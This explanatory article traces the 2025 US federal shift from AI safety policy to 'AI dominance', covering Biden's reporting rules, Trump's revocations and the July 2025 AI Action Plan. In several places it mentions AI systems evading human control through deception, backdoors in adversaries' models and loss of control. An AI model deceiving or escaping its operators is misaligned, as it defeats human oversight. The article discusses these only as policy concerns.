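# The 2025 United States federal turn from AI safety to AI dominance

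## What did the federal government ask of AI developers before 2025?

In 2025 the United States federal government changed its stated aim in artificial intelligence. Officials under President Joe Biden had described advanced AI mainly as a technology whose risks companies and agencies had to manage. After President Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, his officials described it mainly as a contest that the United States had to win, and they called winning "dominance". The new administration revoked Biden's main order on AI, renamed the federal institute that tested AI models, rescinded an export rule and set out to override state AI laws.

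The companies with the most at stake are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The category has no exact boundary. According to ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Biden White House defined a frontier model as one "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public tests. The group of companies that qualify therefore changes as the technology improves.

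The change also matters to people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of them have published transition plans, which describe how the world could get safely from present AI to superintelligence and who must do what. In several of these plans, the US government had a large job, such as setting and enforcing safety rules. How much the plans lost in 2025 depends partly on how much of that job the government had been doing before. It had been doing rather little, mostly asking developers for information.

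### Promises, orders, regulations and statutes

Federal officials can ask a company for something in four ways, which differ in who must obey and how easily the next administration can undo them.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company. The government can announce it and remind the company of it later, but a company that goes back on its word has not, by that alone, broken a law. (Consumer-protection officials might treat some broken promises as deception of customers. That is a separate case, and they would have to prove it.)

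An executive order is a written instruction from the president that federal agencies must follow. It affects a private company only where Congress has already given the president some power over companies and the president tells an agency to use that power. The next president can revoke the order with a signature, as early as the first day in office.

Agencies write regulations under authority from Congress. A regulation binds companies directly, and violations can bring penalties. The agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and then issue a final version, and a later administration normally has to repeat those steps to repeal it. A statute is an act of Congress that stands until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. The other binding instruments depend on statutes, because an agency that regulates without statutory authority will lose in court.

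### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Biden's White House began with promises. On 21 July 2023 it announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the archived fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight of them. The companies would:

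- test models before major releases by red-teaming, a structured search for flaws and dangerous behaviour, with outside experts taking part;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work and that a thief could copy;
- reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
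- publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do;
- do research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

The companies promised to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or with cyberattacks, control physical systems, or copy themselves. But commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not require new tests of products the companies were already selling. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

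Eight more companies signed up that September, including the chip designer Nvidia and the defence software firm Palantir. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the promises a "bridge to government action". The July text said more explicitly that safety would require new laws, oversight and enforcement, and that the companies intended their promises to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

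### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting threshold

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It covers workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI, and consists mostly of assignments to agencies. The most important part for frontier developers was section 4.2, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them.

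A president needs legal authority to make a private company hand over its test results. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for keeping American industry ready to supply the national defence. The act lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the country's industrial base can do. The president had delegated that power to the Department of Commerce, which had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

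In a proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce explained why a defence statute should apply to general-purpose AI. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products. The government therefore needs to know who is developing the most capable models, whether those models are reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an attacker could disable or manipulate them. It also has to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons, which is why the results of a company's safety tests count as defence information. The reasoning holds together, but the legal basis was narrow. The clause Commerce relied on lets officials collect facts but gives them no power to forbid a training run or hold back a product.

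The reports covered what Biden called dual-use foundation models. He defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and useful across many contexts. To qualify, a model also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His three examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

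A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to report:

- its current and planned training activity, with the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, was to write testing guidance. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

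Nobody can check a model against a definition like that before the model exists, so Biden set technical criteria to use instead until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The main one was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Training compute is a practical trigger because developers know their compute budget in advance, but it is only an indirect sign of how dangerous a model is.

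The usual estimate of training compute is short:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from counting. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Take a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

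6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

That is 10 per cent below the threshold, so on this estimate the developer would not have to report the model. It would have to if it used about 16.7 trillion tokens. The counting rules matter this close to the threshold. Commerce's proposal counted a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as two operations. A company that counted them as one would have arrived at 4.5 × 10^25 and thought it was well below the threshold. Commerce also counted fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, as part of training. The formula above covers only the first, larger stage, so the developer in the example has 10^25 operations left for the rest of training.

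The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month is a more realistic estimate. Under the two thresholds, officials would hear about the machines capable of a reportable run as well as the run itself.

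On 26 January 2024, within the 90 days that Biden's order allowed, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed to turn the survey into a standing regulation. Every quarter, companies would report any reportable training run planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, which is a light burden for some of the richest companies in the world. Commerce also wrote that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so at that date the duty applied mainly to models that companies were about to build.

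A proposed regulation is not binding until the agency finalizes it. In autumn 2024, the duty to report still rested on an executive order and a survey. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records.

### The AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements

Officials needed staff and access to examine models themselves rather than rely on companies' reports, and the Biden administration sought both without compulsion. It announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, on 1 November 2023, two days after the order (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The Department of Commerce's founding announcement (2023) said the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, provide testing environments for researchers, and evaluate the most advanced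 models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. A year after the order, the department had a staffed institute and a consortium of about 280 member organisations working on AI safety.

The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Government and company researchers would also study together how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

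This access went further than the executive order, which a company could satisfy by submitting documents without letting officials test the model. But the access was also easier to lose, since the memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announced terms also include no power to delay or block a release. If the testers had found something alarming in an unreleased model, they could have told the company and other officials, but the company would still have decided what to do about it.

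Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024) gave the institute a firmer place in government but no more authority over companies. It made the institute the main federal point of contact for voluntary safety testing. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation", for their capacity to aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological and chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months into the next presidency. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observed that the memorandum mostly concerned how the government would adopt and use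 AI, with competition against China in the background. In the memorandum, Biden wrote that the United States must lead the world in developing safe AI, and he warned against ceding its technological edge to competitors. Federal policy therefore used the language of a race before Trump returned, though Biden had tied it to safety testing and international rules.

### No licence, no required test, no statute

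At the end of 2024, a company in the United States could train a model of any size and release it without a licence or other federal approval, and no agency could require the model to pass a safety test first. The reporting duty did not clearly require companies to test their models either. Until NIST's guidance was ready, they had to report the results of whatever red-teaming they had chosen to do. Biden's order stated that existing laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, still applied to the use of AI, but those laws mostly deal with harm to particular people after it happens. The AI diffusion rule, which the administration issued in its last days, restricted exports of advanced chips and some model weights but did not restrict the release of models within the United States.

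Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, described Commerce's reporting proposal as a step taken "in absence of federal legislation". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the October memorandum in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) and urged the government to move "from voluntary commitments toward compulsory requirements", whoever won the coming election. So the federal safety policy that Trump could undo in January 2025 consisted of a reporting duty that by Commerce's count fell on at most 15 companies, a long list of assignments to agencies, and a testing programme that two developers had joined voluntarily.

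## What did the January 2025 orders revoke, and what took its place?

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked Biden's AI order, Order 14110. On 23 January he signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set a new policy and started a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Together, the two orders ended the presidential instruction to collect reports from developers. They left most other measures in place until they were reviewed, and put no new duty on developers.

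### The two orders

Little of Order 14148 concerns AI. Trump used it to revoke 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by his later count in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, on subjects from Arctic drilling to pandemic testing. Order 14110 is one line in the list. In the opening section, Trump justified the revocations by citing diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but did not mention AI. He told the heads of two White House policy councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders, and gave his national security advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

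Order 14179 takes up about a page of the Federal Register and deals only with AI. In it, Trump declared it the policy of the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order required the national security advisor, the president's science and technology assistant and his special advisor for AI and crypto to review every action taken under Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with this policy or stood in its way. The law firm Davis Polk identified the last two officials as Michael Kratsios, a managing director of the data-labelling company Scale AI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist.

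Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The three officials also had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan.

The White House contributed to the confusion between the orders. Its fact sheet of 23 January, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), said that "today's" order revoked Biden's. The opening of Order 14179 also says that it revokes certain AI policies, but none of its operative clauses revokes anything, and it later refers to Order 14110 as already revoked. Trump settled the question on 17 March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025), that named Order 14148 as the revoking order. He sent the letter under the statutes on emergency powers. Biden had told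 Congress in *House Document 118-75* that he was relying on those powers for one part of Order 14110, the new record-keeping and reporting about foreign customers who rent American cloud computing, including to train large AI models.

### What ended at once and what waited

Revoking an executive order ends its instructions to agencies, but the guidance, memoranda and agreements they have already produced stay in place until someone withdraws them. Much of Order 14110 was a list of one-time tasks. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that, by the Biden administration's own account, agencies had met their goals apart from a few 2025 deadlines. For that reason, the Council on Foreign Relations judged in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* that the repeal had "little substantive impact".

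That judgement fits the one-off jobs better than the compute reports, which were meant to continue as companies trained new models. Davis Polk concluded that the repeal nullified the duty to report safety-test results. This is clearly right about the presidential instruction to the Commerce Department, which ended on 20 January. But Commerce's survey rested on its delegated powers under the Defense Production Act, and Trump did not revoke that delegation. He also wrote in both January orders that they did not impair agencies' legal authority. Commerce could therefore have kept collecting reports, or could start again, without a new statute. The department had never finalized its proposed regulation, and the public record does not show whether it formally withdrew the survey or just stopped using it.

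Guidance that agencies had already published stayed in place, subject to the review. Davis Polk warned that the review could endanger recommendations in the many reports Biden had ordered, on subjects such as cybersecurity, bioengineering, education and civil rights. It is hard to say how many survived, because Trump did not require the three officials to publish their findings, so an outsider has to trace each document separately. The review was to begin "immediately" and had no clear end date. The Council on Foreign Relations described a 180-day review, but Trump attached that deadline only to the action plan.

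The AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on Order 14110 in the way the reports did. Trump mentioned neither the agreements nor the institute in either order, and nothing he signed in January ended them. Further government testing of models depended on the Commerce Department and the two companies.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 also outlasted both orders, but it faced two reviews. The review under Order 14179 covered it because Biden had called for it in Order 14110. In the other review, the national security advisor had 45 days to examine it along with other memoranda. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Trump might keep most of it and cut only the parts that regulated companies or required them to report, since Biden had written it partly to strengthen American leadership in AI. The advisor's recommendations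 went to the president, with no requirement to publish them, and it is unclear from the public record how much of the memorandum agencies continued to follow.

The January list did not include two orders on AI that Biden had signed in his last weeks. One was meant to open federal land for data centres. The other was on cybersecurity. Later that year, Trump removed its pilot project on using AI to protect energy infrastructure and its mandate for the Defense Department to adopt advanced AI for cyber defence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations' Requirements*. Neither measure had burdened AI developers. Trump presented the change as a move away from "censorship".

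### The budget office's rules

The rules on the government's own use of AI are the clearest case of replacement. Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, had issued two memoranda, which King & Spalding summarised in *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025). M-24-10 directed agencies to appoint chief AI officers, write AI strategies and apply minimum safeguards wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. M-24-18 covered purchasing and was partly meant to keep agencies from depending on a single supplier.

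Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise both of Biden's AI memos. On 3 April 2025, about ten days late, it issued replacements numbered M-25-21 and M-25-22. OMB put more weight on speed and on buying American AI, but kept many of Biden's safeguards for the government's own use of AI. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, guard against dependence on one supplier, and test and monitor their riskier systems, now all classed as "high-impact" AI. These rules reach a frontier developer only when it sells to an agency, and nobody wrote an equivalent replacement for the reporting duty.

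### The administration's reasons

The orders contain little argument. The fuller case is in the fact sheet and in Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of leaders and technology executives. Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was the title of an earlier conference in the series (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

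In the fact sheet, the White House called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and "onerous", and argued that they would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised the repeal on similar grounds, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Calling the rules in force burdensome is hard to defend, because no company needed a licence and Commerce's estimate of the paperwork for all covered companies combined equals the work of two or three full-time employees.

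The claim is more reasonable as a forecast. Biden's officials had said openly that they wanted binding laws to follow, and Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". But someone could worry about that and still want the reports. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that computing thresholds are a poor measure of risk, but agreed that the data would help the government understand the industry and its vulnerabilities. Its objection is an argument for better thresholds. By June 2026, some executives at frontier developers were telling Politico that Trump's improvised oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web (2026).

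Vance said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often companies that already led the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The question is fair because compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more customers. Vance pointed to small firms that had blocked European users to avoid the costs of the EU's data-protection law.

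Vance also promised not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students". Order 14110 was a poor example of that danger, because virtually no model then in use, let alone a student's, reached its compute threshold. A defender of Vance could still point to the risk from future policy, since a fixed threshold catches smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, and a later licensing law might have been much harder on newcomers. The administration also associated itself with established firms. On 21 January, the day after the revocation, Trump announced the Stargate Project, in which OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX aimed to put $500 billion into data centres and other infrastructure.

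In Order 14179, Trump wrote that American AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Vance's examples were image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. This complaint has some bearing on the parts of Order 14110 about equity and civil rights, but not on the requirements to report on training runs, model weights and weapons tests, which were revoked with them. It is also in some tension with the complaint about government control, because a promise that American AI will be free from bias requires somebody to decide what counts as bias, and Trump did not say in January who would.

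**Competition with China.** Neither Trump's order nor the fact sheet names China. Vance didn't name it either, but he clearly meant China when he spoke of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. He also warned other countries against the cheap, subsidised 5G equipment that such regimes export. The administration argued that the country that builds fastest will lead, and that precaution slows building. Vance said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

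Nearly all of Biden's officials would have agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China. They disagreed with the Trump administration over whether safety measures would make it lose that lead, and the administration offered no evidence that the reporting duty had delayed anyone. The revocation also seems to work against one of Vance's aims, which was to protect American AI from theft, because Order 14110 had required developers to tell the government how they protected their model weights. The administration kept the export controls on AI chips to China, as King & Spalding pointed out, so its case against regulation did not extend to rules aimed at a rival.

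### Replies to the Paris speech

Vance ended by saying he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Many accounts leave out this qualification. He compared AI to a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which was dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. He did not say which safety concerns the administration would still address, or which agency would handle them.

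The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance's speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of European-style precaution and a defence of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try out a new technology without asking first. American developers already had that freedom under Biden. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), described a widening three-way international rift over AI, which critics feared could set the stage for humanity's downfall.

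The law firms Davis Polk and King & Spalding both expected states to pass more AI laws in the absence of federal ones, so a developer freed from one light federal duty might instead face different duties in different states. Companies had to wait for the action plan to learn the administration's own programme. The National Science Foundation began collecting public comments on the plan on 6 February.

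## What does the July 2025 AI Action Plan tell agencies to do?

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Most of the plan is about building AI faster, using it more widely and selling it abroad. In a smaller part, the White House asks agencies to test leading models for dangerous abilities, fund research into how the models work, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, prepare for AI failures and protect AI facilities. The plan imposes no safety duties on developers. By late 2026 agencies had published several model tests and some draft guidance, but much of the rest was unfinished or impossible to trace.

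### Recommendations and three binding orders

The plan has no legal force of its own. The White House describes its contents as "policy recommendations" in the introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a law firm note, calls them nonbinding goals. Agencies have to carry them out with the powers and money that Congress has already given them. An agency that does nothing breaks no law, but it may displease the president, who can usually dismiss its head.

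Counts of the plan's recommendations vary. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a progress review by a Washington policy institute, counts 103, while GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* gives "more than 90". The total probably depends on how one counts the bullet points, since some contain several tasks and one, on keeping national-security tests up to date, appears word for word in two places.

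The White House grouped the recommendations under three pillars. The innovation pillar includes repealing regulations, encouraging the release of models that anyone can download, and steering some AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, electricity and chip factories. The international diplomacy and security pillar covers exports, export controls and tests of American models for dangerous abilities.

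Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, and these do bind agencies. Under Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it is truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these rules and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model. In January, Trump had not said who would decide what counts as bias. For federal purchases, he now gave that job to the budget office and the heads of agencies. He also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, so the order does not apply to developers that sell nothing to the government.

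Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, turbines and chips they depend on. Agencies must look for environmental reviews they can shorten or skip, and the Commerce Department must launch a programme of financial support. The order also revokes Biden's order on federal land for data centres, which Trump had left in place in January, and replaces it with Trump's own offer of federal land.

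In Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose export packages that run from chips to finished applications. Each proposal must include measures to secure the models. Commerce had received 78 applications by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, but had not publicly named a package it would support. The Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites for its first round of data centres, and none was finished.

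Trump issued no comparable order for the plan's safety provisions that day. In January 2026 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, testified at a hearing that would help inform new AI legislation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The Wilson Center reports that Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

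### Testing models for national-security risks

The White House gave the job of testing frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI is to evaluate these systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The testing remained voluntary for developers. The White House also saw the tests as a way to learn what dangerous capabilities foreign adversaries would soon have, since American models lead the field.

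The plan also tells CAISI to check adversaries' models for back doors, agencies to recruit leading researchers, and NIST to publish guidelines that help agencies run their own tests. It says regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This recommendation is the closest the plan comes to regulating models, and it gives no regulator a new power or a deadline.

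Agencies have visibly acted on this part of the plan. The Wilson Center found that by August 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. All three are Chinese models. Tests of unreleased American models are harder to judge from outside because nobody has to publish the results. The Wilson Center could not tell from the public record how agencies were using the published evaluations.

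CAISI has also helped to build new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemical procedures that could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI developed it with the centre, which had by then been renamed again, as CAISSI. The roughly 30 frontier models tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. A more worrying result for safeguards was that models usually answered questions even after flagging them as potentially dual-use. The partnership dates from February 2025, five months before the plan, so this work cannot be credited entirely to the plan.

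The testing programme looked less secure by November 2026, when staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a weaker source, adds that the centre had stopped publishing research. The White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released the text. Outsiders therefore could not compare the tests with it.

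### Research on interpretability, control and robustness

The White House concedes in the plan that experts often cannot explain why a frontier model gave a particular answer. It says this makes the models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

The plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launch a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), control (methods for keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make the model fail). The White House also asks that the next national AI research plan prioritise these subjects, and calls for a hackathon in which university researchers look for weaknesses in AI systems.

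For people worried about superintelligence, this may be the most valuable part of the plan. A developer that cannot tell why its model behaves as it does will struggle to show that a much more capable successor is safe. The research is just as useful for that purpose despite its military motive, since a method that helps an officer trust a targeting system might also help a developer spot deception in its model.

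It is hard to find out what came of the DARPA programme and the hackathon. The Wilson Center mentions neither in its review, and it classes 33 of the 103 recommendations as impossible to verify publicly. DARPA does some of its work without publicity and could have started something without linking it to the plan, so the omission is only weak evidence of neglect.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

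The White House used its firmest safety wording for biology. Some companies make DNA and other nucleic acids to order, which helps researchers but could also help someone assemble a dangerous virus. The plan recommends that the government "require" every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and verify their customers. Under the plan, agencies should enforce this instead of relying on "voluntary attestation", in which people declare that they follow the rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy should also "convene" government and industry to set up a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, who might otherwise take a refused order to another supplier.

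The idea is good because it applies when an attacker needs a physical product, whichever AI model gave the advice. It also fits the administration's dislike of regulating models, since it would put the duty on research institutions rather than AI developers.

Yet the Wilson Center found no new government-wide rule with the promised enforcement and no information-sharing scheme. A 2024 framework still applies to federal life-sciences funding, and it relies on attestation, the weakness the White House had set out to fix. The Wilson Center acknowledges that some work may not be public, but that explanation is less convincing here than for DARPA, because thousands of laboratories would need to see a rule to follow it.

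### Incidents and the security of AI facilities

To prepare for AI failures, the White House recommends that NIST and CAISI work with industry to include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency should revise its response playbooks so that security officials consult CAISI and their agency's chief AI officer. The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre for sharing warnings about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure, and several departments should encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities.

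None of this would require a company to report an AI accident. Morgan Peirce of CNAS called the incident measures welcome but insufficient, because the government and companies also need to plan and practise together before something goes wrong. The Wilson Center reports no progress on the playbooks or the warning centre. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the November 2026 midterms, the podcast host Rob Wiblin still listed mandatory incident reporting among the things Congress might pass.

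The AI Action Plan sets a much higher security standard for the government's own AI facilities than for the companies that make the AI. Data centres that run models for the military and intelligence agencies must withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states, and the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to "create" technical standards for them. Officials are only to "collaborate" with leading private developers on protection against hackers, disloyal staff and other threats. But those developers hold the weights of the most capable models, which makes them an obvious target for foreign spies. Janet Egan of CNAS thought mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary.

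According to the Wilson Center, NIST has since published a first draft of guidance on threats to AI data centres, SP 800-239, with basic recommendations. In a later national security memorandum, NSPM-11, Trump directed agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing and to form security partnerships with companies. This gave part of the plan the presidential instruction it had lacked in July 2025, but as the Wilson Center describes it, the memorandum instructs agencies rather than companies. In late 2026 Wiblin still thought it entirely possible that the Chinese government was stealing model weights from American companies, and he suggested that Congress could make the companies fix their security before training more powerful models.

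### What the plan leaves out

In the plan, the White House does not propose requiring frontier developers to test their models, report their training runs or pause when a test goes badly. It could have recommended a statute to impose these duties, even if they don't belong in a list of jobs for agencies. It could also have told Commerce to resume collecting reports under the Defense Production Act, which the plan does cite, but as a way to invest in manufacturing technology.

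Some recommendations would reduce existing pressure on developers. One is to review all Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to ensure they do not "unduly burden AI innovation", and to seek changes to the commission's past orders and settlements where appropriate. The commission enforces consumer-protection law, so the review could weaken one of the few checks on companies that break their voluntary commitments.

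The plan makes no recommendation specifically about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The research on control is relevant, and CAISI could test for loss of control under the broad category of national security risks. But the White House's examples of these risks are cyberattacks, weapons and security vulnerabilities, whereas Biden's definition of a reportable model explicitly included the ability to evade human control through deception. In the introduction, the White House promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks" but doesn't say which agency will do it.

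The plan also does not prepare for AI far beyond present systems. Insurance Journal (2025), a trade publication, criticized it for not addressing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The plan's one measure on computing power in a national emergency is to give the Defense Department priority access to it, and the plan has no provision for shutting computers down.

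### How safety-minded readers judged it

Several safety-minded readers were pleased with the plan in 2025. Caleb Withers of CNAS recalled that it had been unclear whether the former AI Safety Institute would survive the new administration, and hoped that its central role in the plan would help it attract talent and work with industry. LawAI, a legal research institute, was "particularly excited" about the sections on testing and interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists found much the same sections promising but disliked the provisions on state regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, listed six areas where it thought the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk.

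They were partly right about testing. CAISI survived and published evaluations. But LawAI wanted the government to have the people, expertise and legal authority to guard against the risks, and the plan offers no new authority. By October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was proposing ways to strengthen a later executive order on frontier AI. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

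Other readers thought the plan fell short from the start. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, put interpretability and model behaviour first among the "high-stakes gaps". This is a strange complaint about the text, since the plan includes a section on interpretability that starts from the same worry. It looks better as a prediction, because a year later the Wilson Center had no progress to report on the main research programme. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, welcomed the attention to incident response but found less about making systems robust. That criticism understates the DARPA proposal, but it is fair to the incident provisions, most of which apply only after something has failed.

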